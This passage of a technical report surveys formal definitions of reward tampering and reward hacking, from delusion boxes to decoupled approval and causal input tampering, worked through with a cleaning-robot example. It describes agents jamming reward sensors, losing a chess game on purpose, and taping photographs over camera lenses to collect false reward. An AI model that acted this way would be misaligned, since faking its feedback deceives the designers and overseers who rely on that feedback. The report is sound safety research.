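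The *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal has length $m$, and reaching the goal honestly takes $l$ steps. The box is then worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-m}$ and honest work at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent will use the box by the time $P$ exceeds $2^{m-l}$. With $m=3$ and $l=10$, any probability above 1/128 is enough.

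The *prediction-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. Every wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, by weight, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ mistakes before it can predict an environment $q$. With AIXI's prior, it could make about 1,000 mistakes before it can predict a world that takes a 1,000-bit program to describe. It makes fewer mistakes learning only that the world contains a box, because many worlds contain one and their weights add up. Once the agent believes the box exists, it programs the box to produce something trivially predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

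These two agents have to blind themselves to get what they want, but the reward-seeker can overwrite the reward and let the rest of the observation through. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, except that the agent can still think clearly and observe the world. They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" program that always sets the box to return 0. The reward-seeker then receives 1 exactly as long as its original code is running, so an ideal reward-seeker that knows its environment behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive, and would still have a reason to guard against threats after fixing its own reward.

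The *knowledge-seeking* agent is the exception. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the environments that still fit its history, so it does best when its observations reduce that weight as much as possible. It wrote the box's program itself, so it learns little from the output. It can still learn from the inner environment, but the box would hide those observations. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box, and that this kind of agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. Their argument covers only the ideal version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

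The argument also requires that the box's programs cannot generate random observations, a condition added in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Without it, an agent that wants improbable histories could program the box to toss a fair coin and watch it indefinitely, because each toss halves the probability of the history so far. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same weakness in agents that seek entropy. Noise in the environment distracts them from finding out which environment they are in.

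Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, studied a later design that does not count noise as information. It maximises information gain, which *AIXIjs* (2017) computes as the drop in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. The agent gains nothing from another toss of a coin it already knows is fair, and its total gain can never exceed its initial uncertainty. This fixes the knowledge-seeker, but a robot built this way would study the floor and have no goal of cleaning it. Hibbard objects that designers need an approach that works for many kinds of goal, and proposes defining utility on a learned model of the world.

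### One lamp, two descriptions

The delusion box shows why an agent might want to alter its input, but the split it relies on does not define tampering. The following derivation is original to this report and uses the cleaning robot's lamp as its example.

Suppose the robot's sensor reads the brightness of the floor. In the dim room, a clean floor reads 8 and a dirty floor reads 4. The lamp makes the light ten times as strong, so the readings become 80 and 40.

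One modeller puts both the floor and the lamp in the inner environment, which outputs 8, 4, 80 or 40. The filter is always the identity, and switching on the lamp is an ordinary action in the room.

Another modeller treats the lamp as part of the filter. The inner environment then contains only the floor in dim light and outputs 8 or 4. Switching on the lamp changes the filter from $d(y)=y$ to $d(y)=10y$.

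| Lamp | Floor | Inner output, lamp in the world | Inner output, lamp in the filter | Robot receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Clean | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Off | Dirty | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| On | Clean | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| On | Dirty | 40 | 4 | 40 |

The robot receives the same readings either way. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two models, then for every series of actions and observations

$$p(o_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n},M_1)=p(o_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n},M_2).$$

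By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two models' probabilities after any amount of data is the ratio they had at the start:

$$\frac{p(M_1\mid \text{data})}{p(M_2\mid \text{data})}=\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}.$$

The robot has touched the filter in the second model but not in the first, so the same movement of the same switch counts as tampering under the simple definition only in the second.

The second modeller can also account for a real lamp's other effects, even though Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot react to the filter. For example, the lamp may wake a cat that then walks across the floor. An action has two parts, so flipping the switch can send one part to the filter, which multiplies the reading, and the other to the inner environment, where the cat wakes. The readings still agree at every step.

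The same rewriting removes any filter. If we treat the inner environment and the delusion box together as a new inner environment, and put an identity filter after it, then the photograph taped to the lens is just another object in the room, and no agent ever uses a delusion box. Ring and Orseau come close to saying this when they describe the combined system as an environment like any other, in which the agent happens to be able to modify its inputs.

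Their threshold argument still holds, because it needs only the probability that some available action secures a reward of 1 from then on. But it applies equally to actions nobody would call delusion, since honest work can also secure that reward. If one thorough scrub would keep a room's floor clean forever, the same argument implies that the robot will scrub.

A prior could still favour one model, for instance the one with the shorter program, but program length depends on the programming language. Genewein and colleagues explain that changing the language adds at most the length of a fixed interpreter, which theorists often treat as negligible in the limit. Two descriptions of a lamp may differ in length by far less than that, so changing the language could reverse the preference. Even if one description were clearly shorter, it need not match what the camera is for. Everitt, Krakovna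 and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a related result for rewards, in which two opposite true rewards produce identical observations.

### A constraint on beliefs instead of a list of acts

If a designer can't tell from the data where the filter begins, they might try to remove the motive for tampering without defining which acts count as tampering. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes doing this with an agent that treats rewards as evidence about what somebody wants. A constraint on the agent's beliefs stops it from planning to fake that evidence.

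The person who gives the rewards has a utility function $u^*$ over states of the world, and the agent does not know $u^*$. The agent takes a single action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. The person observes the state and gives an inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent receives $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ is a filter like Ring and Orseau's, except that it acts only on the reward and is part of the state. If the agent has jammed its reward sensor at 1, $d_s$ turns every inner reward into 1.

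The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, predicts events: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$ there. The second, $C$, concerns the person's wishes, and $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. $C$ also implies a prediction about rewards. $C(r\mid s)$ is the combined probability of all the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$. To value an action, the agent averages over the states and rewards that it expects:

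$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r),\qquad \bar u(s,r)=\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

Here $\bar u(s,r)$ is the value that the agent would put on state $s$ once it had received reward $r$ there.

Learning about utility in this way does not by itself remove the motive to tamper. After receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps only the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$, so it values the state at $r$. Everitt and Hutter prove that $V(a)$ then equals the expected reward, which gives the agent the same motive to tamper as a reward-seeker.

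They illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The first, which is correct and has probability 2/3, assigns −1 to losing, and the second assigns +1. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and jam its sensor so that it reports a reward of 1. This reward convinces the agent that the second function is correct, so it values the loss at 1.

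The constraint permits an action only if, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$,

$$B(s\mid a)>0\;\Rightarrow\;B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

In every state the action might lead to, the agent must expect exactly the rewards that its beliefs about the person's wishes imply. Losing with a jammed sensor fails this condition because the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1, while its beliefs about the person's wishes imply only a 1/3 probability of that reward for a loss.

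The theorem follows in two steps. For a permitted action, the agent can replace $B(r\mid s)$ with $C(r\mid s)$, and averaging its later beliefs over the possible rewards returns its present ones:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u).$$

Putting this into the value of the action gives

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reward no longer appears, and the agent judges a permitted action by the state it leads to. In the chess example, a loss is now worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, which is less than the 0 for the neutral position, so the agent has no reason to lose. It can still learn, because the reward it receives changes its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where you should find out whether there is any by looking inside, not by deciding to look.

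The result assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree in every state where the reward sensor is honest, that at least one action satisfies the constraint, and that the sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Without the last assumption, the agent would not learn the person's true wishes from the rewards. The proof covers only one action and one reward.

The agent might consider a utility function that counts any state in which the sensor reports 1 as good. This function is consistent with every reward, honest or faked, and directly assigns high utility to jamming the sensor. Everitt and Hutter therefore prefer utility functions that depend only on the inner state, meaning everything in the state except the filter. As the lamp example shows, somebody has to choose what belongs to the filter.

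### What the constraint permits

The constraint sorts some of the seven cleaning-robot cases well. Suppose the robot is confident that its owner wants a clean floor. If the floor is dirty and a photograph covers the lens, the robot expects a reward of 1 where its beliefs about the owner imply 0, so it may not put the photograph there. This holds whether the photograph hangs in front of the camera or sticks to the lens. The constraint allows the robot to wipe a smudge off the lens, because the rewards afterwards match its beliefs. This improves on the definition by Majha and colleagues, which can count improving the camera's view as wireheading.

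But the constraint applies to the resulting state, whoever caused it. If a photograph has fallen across the lens by accident, any action that leaves the lens covered and the floor dirty breaks the rule. A robot that cannot reach the photograph may then have no permitted action.

The constraint also permits some tampering. If the floor is already clean, taping up the photograph gives a reward of 1, just as the robot's beliefs imply, so the action satisfies the constraint. The model has only one action and one reward, so it leaves out any later spill. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that a permitted action may still distort the reward, and say only that the agent has no motive to choose it for that reason. Their chess example includes two such distortions, a sensor stuck at 0 and a sensor that swaps −1 and 1. Under their definition, both pass in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway.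 But after a loss, the swapped sensor would report 1 with probability 2/3, while the agent's beliefs imply 1/3, so it would pass only if the two utility functions were equally likely.

Everitt and Hutter also tested the constraint in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four filters. One filter left the reward unchanged, one reversed its sign, one fixed it at −3 and one fixed it at 3. An ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state with the reward fixed at 3. Under most settings, the constraint allowed only states whose filter left the reward unchanged. The test confirms that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but Everitt and Hutter wrote the filters into the model by hand.

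The remaining difficulty is finding beliefs $C$ that agree with $B$ wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from a few states where the sensor is known to be accurate, for instance by running the agent in situations where the designers are sure it has not interfered with anything. In each such state, $B$ gives the probability of every reward, and these probabilities form a set of linear equations for the unknown $C(u)$. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy model, which had seven possible rewards and ten utility functions. The designer no longer has to list the forbidden acts, but does have to recognise some states free of tampering, which takes at least a partial answer to the question of what counts as tampering. Everitt and Hutter also consider describing directly how each state distorts the reward, but they point out that a designer who could do that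 would hardly need the constraint, since the agent could maximise the inner reward instead.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extend the idea to whole policies as a "corruption test". A policy passes if the agent expects its future belief in each possible reward function to equal its present belief. There may be no policy that passes, for example when the agent can perfectly predict what its reward-learning component will come to believe. If the agent instead predicts events and learns about rewards with one consistent set of Bayesian beliefs, every policy passes, because such an agent can never expect its beliefs to shift in a particular direction. The test therefore detects disagreement between an agent's predictions and its reward learning, but an agent without that disagreement can still be wrong. Everitt and Hutter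 warn that if such an agent's only evidence is a reward signal, it can't distinguish a state with a corrupted high reward from one that is truly good, and may come to prefer the corrupted state.

An agent can also manipulate what it learns without changing its expected beliefs. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process *unriggable* if no policy changes the reward function that the agent expects to end up with. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The agent still has a 1/2 chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 1/2 chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent will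 make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, *uninfluenceable* learning. A fixed rule assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment, and the agent's observations only help it learn which environment it is in, so no action can change what the right reward is. This would rule out the swap, but somebody has to supply the rule. In the chess example, the rule would be that heads means playing for a white win, whatever the agent did before the toss.

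## Tampering as a gap between true and observed reward

Another approach takes the right reward as given and looks for departures from it. In their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, Everitt and colleagues did this with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. It has a true reward function $\dot R$, their name for the intended reward, and a corruption function $C$ that can change the true reward before it reaches the agent. In state $s$ the agent receives the observed reward

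$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the numbers of states and actions are finite. A state is free of corruption if $C_s$ leaves every reward unchanged. Most reinforcement-learning methods can handle random noise in the reward because it averages out. Corruption is harder to handle because the reward in a state may be wrong in the same direction every time.

### One model for three faults

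The model covers very different faults. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward, so the corruption function for the shower turns every true reward into 1. In another, an intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel, and in the states where it controls the channel, the observed rewards are far from the true ones. The model also covers the CoastRunners boat, which gets a high score for circling but a true reward of 0.

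Everitt and colleagues wanted a model this broad, but its breadth means it defines corruption rather than tampering. The boat did not change how the game computes its score, and the house robot may just have wandered into the shower. The function $C$ gives the size of the error in each state regardless of its cause, so the model does not show whether the agent caused the error.

The model handles wiping the lens well, since this moves the cleaning robot from a state where the true and observed rewards may differ to one where they agree. Whether the robot gets a false reward by turning the camera still depends on which part of the floor the designers care about.

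A photograph over the lens while the floor is clean is a harder case. Each state has only one true reward, so what $C_s$ would do to any other reward makes no difference. Everitt and colleagues note that they could have left out $C$ and defined the model by the pair $\dot R$ and $\hat R$. In that version, the true and observed rewards are both 1 when the camera is covered and the floor is clean, so there is no gap.

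In the model, the agent also always knows which state it is in, so only the reward it observes can be wrong. The paper leaves open what happens if the signal about the state is corrupt, or if the agent can change the corruption function, for instance by building a delusion box.

### The shower and the cakes

An agent's *regret* is the true reward it loses by comparison with an agent that knows exactly which world it is in. Its worst-case regret over a class of worlds $\mathcal M$ is its regret in the world where it loses most. Suppose the class allows every true reward function and every corruption function. The paper's No Free Lunch theorem then holds for every policy $\pi$, over any number of steps:

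$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\check\pi}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi).$$

So no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs every world with a second one, in which the true reward of each state is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a higher true reward in one means an equally lower true reward in the other.

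The house robot faces this problem when it chooses between standing in the shower and baking cakes. If the shower's reward is corrupt, standing there wastes time. But as far as the robot can tell, the shower's reward might be correct and the reward for cakes corrupt.

In a simple numerical example, the robot can be in the shower or the kitchen at each step and observes a reward of 1 in both. The true rewards for shower and kitchen are $(1,0)$ in one world and $(0,1)$ in the other. A robot that spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the shower has an average regret per step of $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second. Its worst-case regret is the larger of these, which is smallest at $p=1/2$, where both equal 1/2. A robot that always stays in the shower has a worst-case regret of 1, so dividing its time equally does as well as the theorem allows. More experience does not help, because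 the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. Telling it that only one state is corrupt would not help either, because that is true in both.

Related work studies rewards that are missing instead of false. In a *monitored* Markov decision process, a separate monitor determines whether and how the agent sees its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees rewards, but its task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem unsolvable if no policy is best for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart, and "hopeless" if every policy is best for at least one of them. With unrestricted corruption, the problem is always hopeless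 in this sense, because a constant true reward fits any set of observations and makes all policies equally good. An agent can recognise a missing reward if it arrives as a blank, but it cannot tell a false reward of 1 from a true one by its value.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by writing down the true reward themselves and hiding it from the agent. Çağatan and Zhao did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), using text versions of small grid worlds. They found that training language models directly on the observed reward widened the gap between it and the true reward.

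### Aiming at the true reward

An obvious response is to build an agent that aims at the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence, as Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning does. Such an agent would avoid the shower if it believed the reward there was false. Everitt and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary one that maximises expected observed reward. They made the task easier than in the No Free Lunch theorem by assuming that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that at least half the states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

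They proved that both agents can still do almost as badly as possible. If the designers cannot vouch for any state in advance, the average regret per step can approach

$$1-\frac{1}{|S|},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states.

Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of the states are corrupt. The agent visits them all and settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. But it would observe the same rewards if the true rewards of the top and bottom states were swapped. In that case, its chosen state is worth only 0.1, and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 is worth 1. The agent never finds this out, so it loses 0.9 at every step. A similar construction works whichever state the agent prefers, provided that its beliefs make it prefer one state to all the others once it has seen every observed reward.

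This is a worst-case result. If an agent has good reason to think the swapped world is unlikely, settling in the top state is a sensible gamble. But Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. An agent that searches for high readings is also likely to find the false ones. The result therefore weakens the case for treating reward as evidence, unless the agent has another way to check what it sees.

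### Safe states and a limit on corruption

Everitt and colleagues make learning possible again by restricting where corruption can occur. They assume that the designers have made sure some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the lab, and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt. They reject the simpler assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, because all of their examples violate it.

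As with value reinforcement learning, naming the safe states already requires part of a definition of tampering. Safe states are also of limited use on their own, because an agent that sees only the reward of its current state learns nothing about the shower from being in a safe state.

The limit $q$ seems to need less knowledge, since nobody has to say which states are corrupt. It can help an agent that uses *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, the choice will probably be a good one. With the best threshold, and with high rewards as common as before, the average regret is at most

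$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2,$$

or about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt.

The paper tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and four others had a true reward of 0.9. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the false tile, where its observed reward averaged 0.92 and its true reward averaged below 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 had almost the same observed reward but a true reward of about 0.77. The quantilising agent's true reward fell to about 0.05 when there was only one good tile.

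The limit is on the number of corrupt states, which suits a faulty shower much better than a photograph. Suppose the cleaning robot's floor has ten patches, each clean or dirty, and the true reward is 1 only if all ten are clean. The lens is either covered by a photograph of a clean floor or uncovered, so there are 2,048 states. The observed reward is 1 in all 1,024 states with a covered lens, but it is false in 1,023 of them, so one photograph can corrupt almost half of all the states. If a quantilising robot chose among the 1,025 states with an observed reward of 1, the floor would be clean in only two of them. The modeller could instead treat "lens covered" as a single state, but the model requires the true reward to depend only on the state, and in that state it would also depend on whether the floor was clean.

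Recent work often limits the frequency of corruption instead. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), an adversary has a fixed probability at each step of being able to replace the reward with any number. It can also falsify the next state the learner sees, again with a fixed probability. The 2017 model does not allow this second kind of corruption. Assuming a fixed probability suits outside interference, which the learner cannot make more frequent, but not tampering, where an agent can go to one corrupt state and stay there.

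*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to the automatic checkers that reward language models for correct answers. If a checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of correct ones, the average observed reward is 0.1 for a wrong answer and 0.8 for a correct one. Subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing by 0.7 restores the averages to 0 and 1. But this works only if the assumed error rates match the checker's error rates on the answers the model gives. If the model finds one wrong answer that the checker always accepts, it can repeat that answer, and the correction will not remove the false reward.

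### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can learn the reward of a state only by visiting it. If the shower gives a falsely high reward, the agent can't find evidence against it in any other state. With *decoupled* feedback, an agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about the reward of a state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. The house robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether standing in the shower is worth anything.

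A case with two states shows how much this helps. Suppose at most one state is corrupt, and the agent hears in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. If this were false, both states would be corrupt, so the report must be true. An ordinary agent would see a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second. It could rule out only true rewards of $(1,0)$, since that would need two corrupt states. The true rewards might still be $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$.

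Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can learn the true reward function if, for every state, it can get a report from at least one safe state or from more than $2q$ states. With $q=2$, five reports are enough, because at most two can be false and the majority must be right. The average regret of an agent that aims at the true reward then falls to zero over time.

They judge that a supervisor's careful evaluations in the lab could meet this condition, and so could stories about what people value, since an agent can hear a story about any state in many different places. Watching what a person does is less reliable because it mostly gives information about nearby states. In their example, a robot always misperceives the person's action in one of two states, and the action it sees suggests that the person prefers that state. The other state gives it no evidence about the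 person's preferences, so the robot can stay in the wrong state for good.

The proof assumes that whether a report is false depends on where the agent receives it, and that reports are true in most places. These assumptions are plausible for a broken sensor. But if someone has rewritten the story collection, or the supervisor has a consistent bias, the agent will receive the same false report everywhere, so the majority will be wrong. Decoupling therefore protects against tampering only if the agent cannot alter all its sources at once.

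*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) extended the idea to agents that ask a supervisor to rate an action $k$ in state $s$. The supervisor's true rating is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent may receive a corrupted version. The proposed agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, performs one, and asks about the other. It learns only from the rating it receives.

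Suppose a button adds 10 to every rating, and the supervisor rates scrubbing at 1 and pressing the button at −1. An ordinary agent, which receives a rating for the action it just took, gets 1 for scrubbing and 9 for pressing, so it learns to press. If the decoupled agent presses the button, it gets 11 when it asks about scrubbing and 9 when it asks about pressing. If it scrubs, it gets 1 and −1 for the same questions, so scrubbing scores two points more than pressing in both cases.

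In general, let $c_{s'}$ be the amount added to the rating in the state $s'$ that follows the agent's action. Each rating changes the policy in proportion to $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, the direction that makes the queried action more likely. This direction averages to zero over the queries, and $c_{s'}$ does not depend on the query, so the corruption drops out of the average change:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

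Decoupled agents also avoided tampering in Uesato and colleagues' 3D simulations. The method does not require the supervisor to recognise tampering, but the supervisor must be able to judge the long-term consequences of each action. The proof also assumes that interference changes all ratings by the same amount, so it does not cover a button that raises only the rating for pressing it.

### Reward hacking without a channel

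Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dispense with the corruption function and compare two reward functions directly. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of a policy under each. The two functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

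In other words, the functions disagree about which of two policies is better.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. Suppose the robot earns a reward only for the attic. This proxy is hackable because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the robot earns a reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot's policy is a fixed choice of rooms. Two choices sometimes earn the same reward when the owner prefers one, but the choice the owner likes less never earns more.

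This changes if the robot can choose randomly. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the two-room proxy and the owner's standard. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 by the owner's standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is possible, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

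Under the original theorem, any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the theorem left out. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, and these points must not all lie on one line.

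Hackability is different from corruption. Suppose a faulty sensor halves every reward. The observed reward is then wrong wherever the true reward is above 0, but the two reward functions are unhackable because they rank all policies identically. Hackability is also a property of two reward functions and a set of policies, so it can't classify what a robot does on a particular occasion. If a proxy is hackable, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, though the robot may never find that change.

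Skalse and colleagues regard reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the usual distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". If the state records whether a photograph covers the lens, a reward function could in principle penalise the photograph, and tampering would then look like another behaviour that a badly written reward function failed to forbid. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) still uses separate terms for misspecified objectives and direct manipulation of the reward channel, but it applies the same remedy to both.

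*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to errors in an agent's model of how the world changes. Two such models are *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Small errors are usually enough to reverse some ranking, so the paper also defines a weaker version that ignores reversals smaller than a chosen amount. If the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1 percent, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent plans no more than about 11 steps ahead, no reversal can exceed 1 unit of total reward under both models.

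Another recent definition uses a baseline policy. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the proxy must be correlated with the true reward when the agent follows a reference policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

$$J(\pi,R_{\text{true}})<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}}).$$

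*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The definition excludes harmless disagreements between the two rewards, but it can also exclude tampering. Suppose the reference robot cleans half the floor, and a trained robot cleans three quarters of it and then tapes a photograph over its lens. The trained robot has earned more true reward than the reference robot, so its behavior does not count as hacking under this definition, even though its camera can no longer show a spill.

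## Tampering as a change in what the sensor responds to

When a robot tapes a photograph over its lens, the image stops depending on the floor, even if the floor is clean. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues define input tampering by this change in dependence rather than by a gap between two rewards.

Designers assume some relationship between the reward function's input and the features of the world that matter for the task. For the cleaning robot, dirt on the floor should appear as dirt in the image. Some variation in this relationship is harmless. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, for example, the relationship changes whenever the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship "beyond its intended range of variation". In symbols, the observation is

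$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t),$$

where $S_t$ contains the task-relevant features and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation depends on them at time $t$. If we write $\mathcal I$ for the set of settings that the designers mean to allow, the agent tampers when its actions bring about

$$\Theta^O_t\notin\mathcal I.$$

Tampering requires that the agent move the setting out of the allowed set. A photograph that a draught blows across the lens does not count, but one that the robot knocks down by accident does, because the definition requires influence but not intent.

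### Fake diamonds on the lens

The paper's example is a version of the grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent now sees only the four tiles to its upper right. The reward function uses the same view, and the reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles alter what the agent sees. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible positions, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to part of a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

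The grid has one real diamond. Suppose the agent stands where all four tiles it can see are in the goal area. If it has delivered the real diamond, the reward function counts one diamond. If it has instead stepped on the fake-diamond tile four times, the reward function counts four, even though the goal area is empty.

In this example $\Theta^O_t$ records the fakes, and the only allowed setting is to have none, so adding a fake rock counts as tampering even though it earns the agent nothing. The fifth step clears the view and does not count as tampering, because it returns $\Theta^O_t$ to the allowed setting. Walking changes which diamonds appear in the image, but the agent's position is part of $S_t$, so walking never changes $\Theta^O_t$. The definition is easy to apply here because the modellers put everything that can alter $\Theta^O_t$ on two labelled tiles, but a real room has no such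 labels.

### Why the full state is the wrong comparison

Everitt and colleagues compare the observation with task-relevant features because comparing it with the full state of the world would miss the obvious cases of tampering. A camera usually shows whatever is in front of it, and it still does when the robot holds up a picture. The rule that turns the state of the world into an image hasn't changed, but the image no longer depends on the floor.

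This definition solves the problem of the hanging photograph, which counted as an ordinary act on the world wherever we drew the agent's boundary. With either the hanging or the taped photograph, the image no longer depends on the floor, so the definition can treat the two alike without our having to draw a boundary at the lens or the chip.

The formula still lets the modeller choose where to record the photograph. $S_t$ contains the task-relevant features and any other aspects of the world that $\Theta^O_t$ does not capture, so a modeller could include the photograph in $S_t$ as one more object in the room. Then $\Theta^O_t$ never changes, and by the formula no tampering takes place. The same difficulty arose with the lamp for delusion boxes, and here too both models predict exactly the same images.

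### Adding dirt to the floor

A footnote in the paper gives the relationship a more practical meaning, which Everitt and colleagues call somewhat loose. It is the effect that intervening on a task-relevant feature would have on the reward function's input one time step later. For the cleaning robot, somebody could put dirt on the floor, leave everything else alone, and see whether the image changes. The result is the same whether the modeller recorded the photograph in $S_t$ or in $\Theta^O_t$, because the photograph stays in place during the experiment.

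One way to put a number on the response is to let $D=1$ if a patch of floor is dirty and $D=0$ if it is clean, and to compute

$$\Delta=\big|\,\mathbb E[O_t\mid \mathrm{do}(D_{t-1}=1)]-\mathbb E[O_t\mid \mathrm{do}(D_{t-1}=0)]\,\big|.$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(D=1)$ means that somebody sets $D$ to 1 from outside, whatever would otherwise have happened. The brightness sensor from the lamp example reads 8 for a clean patch in a dim room and 4 for a dirty one. It starts out facing the middle of the room, so its response is 4 to dirt in the middle and 0 to dirt in the corner. In the one case with a smudge on the lens, the smudge halves the light. The responses after each of the seven acts are as follows.

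| What the robot does | Response to dirt in the middle | Response to dirt in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scrubs the floor | 4 | 0 |
| 2. Turns the camera to a clean corner | 0 | 4 |
| 3. Wipes the lens | 4 (up from 2) | 0 |
| 4. Switches on the lamp | 40 | 0 |
| 5. Hangs a photograph in front of the camera | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Tapes the photograph to the lens | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Overwrites the image file at every step | 0 | 0 |

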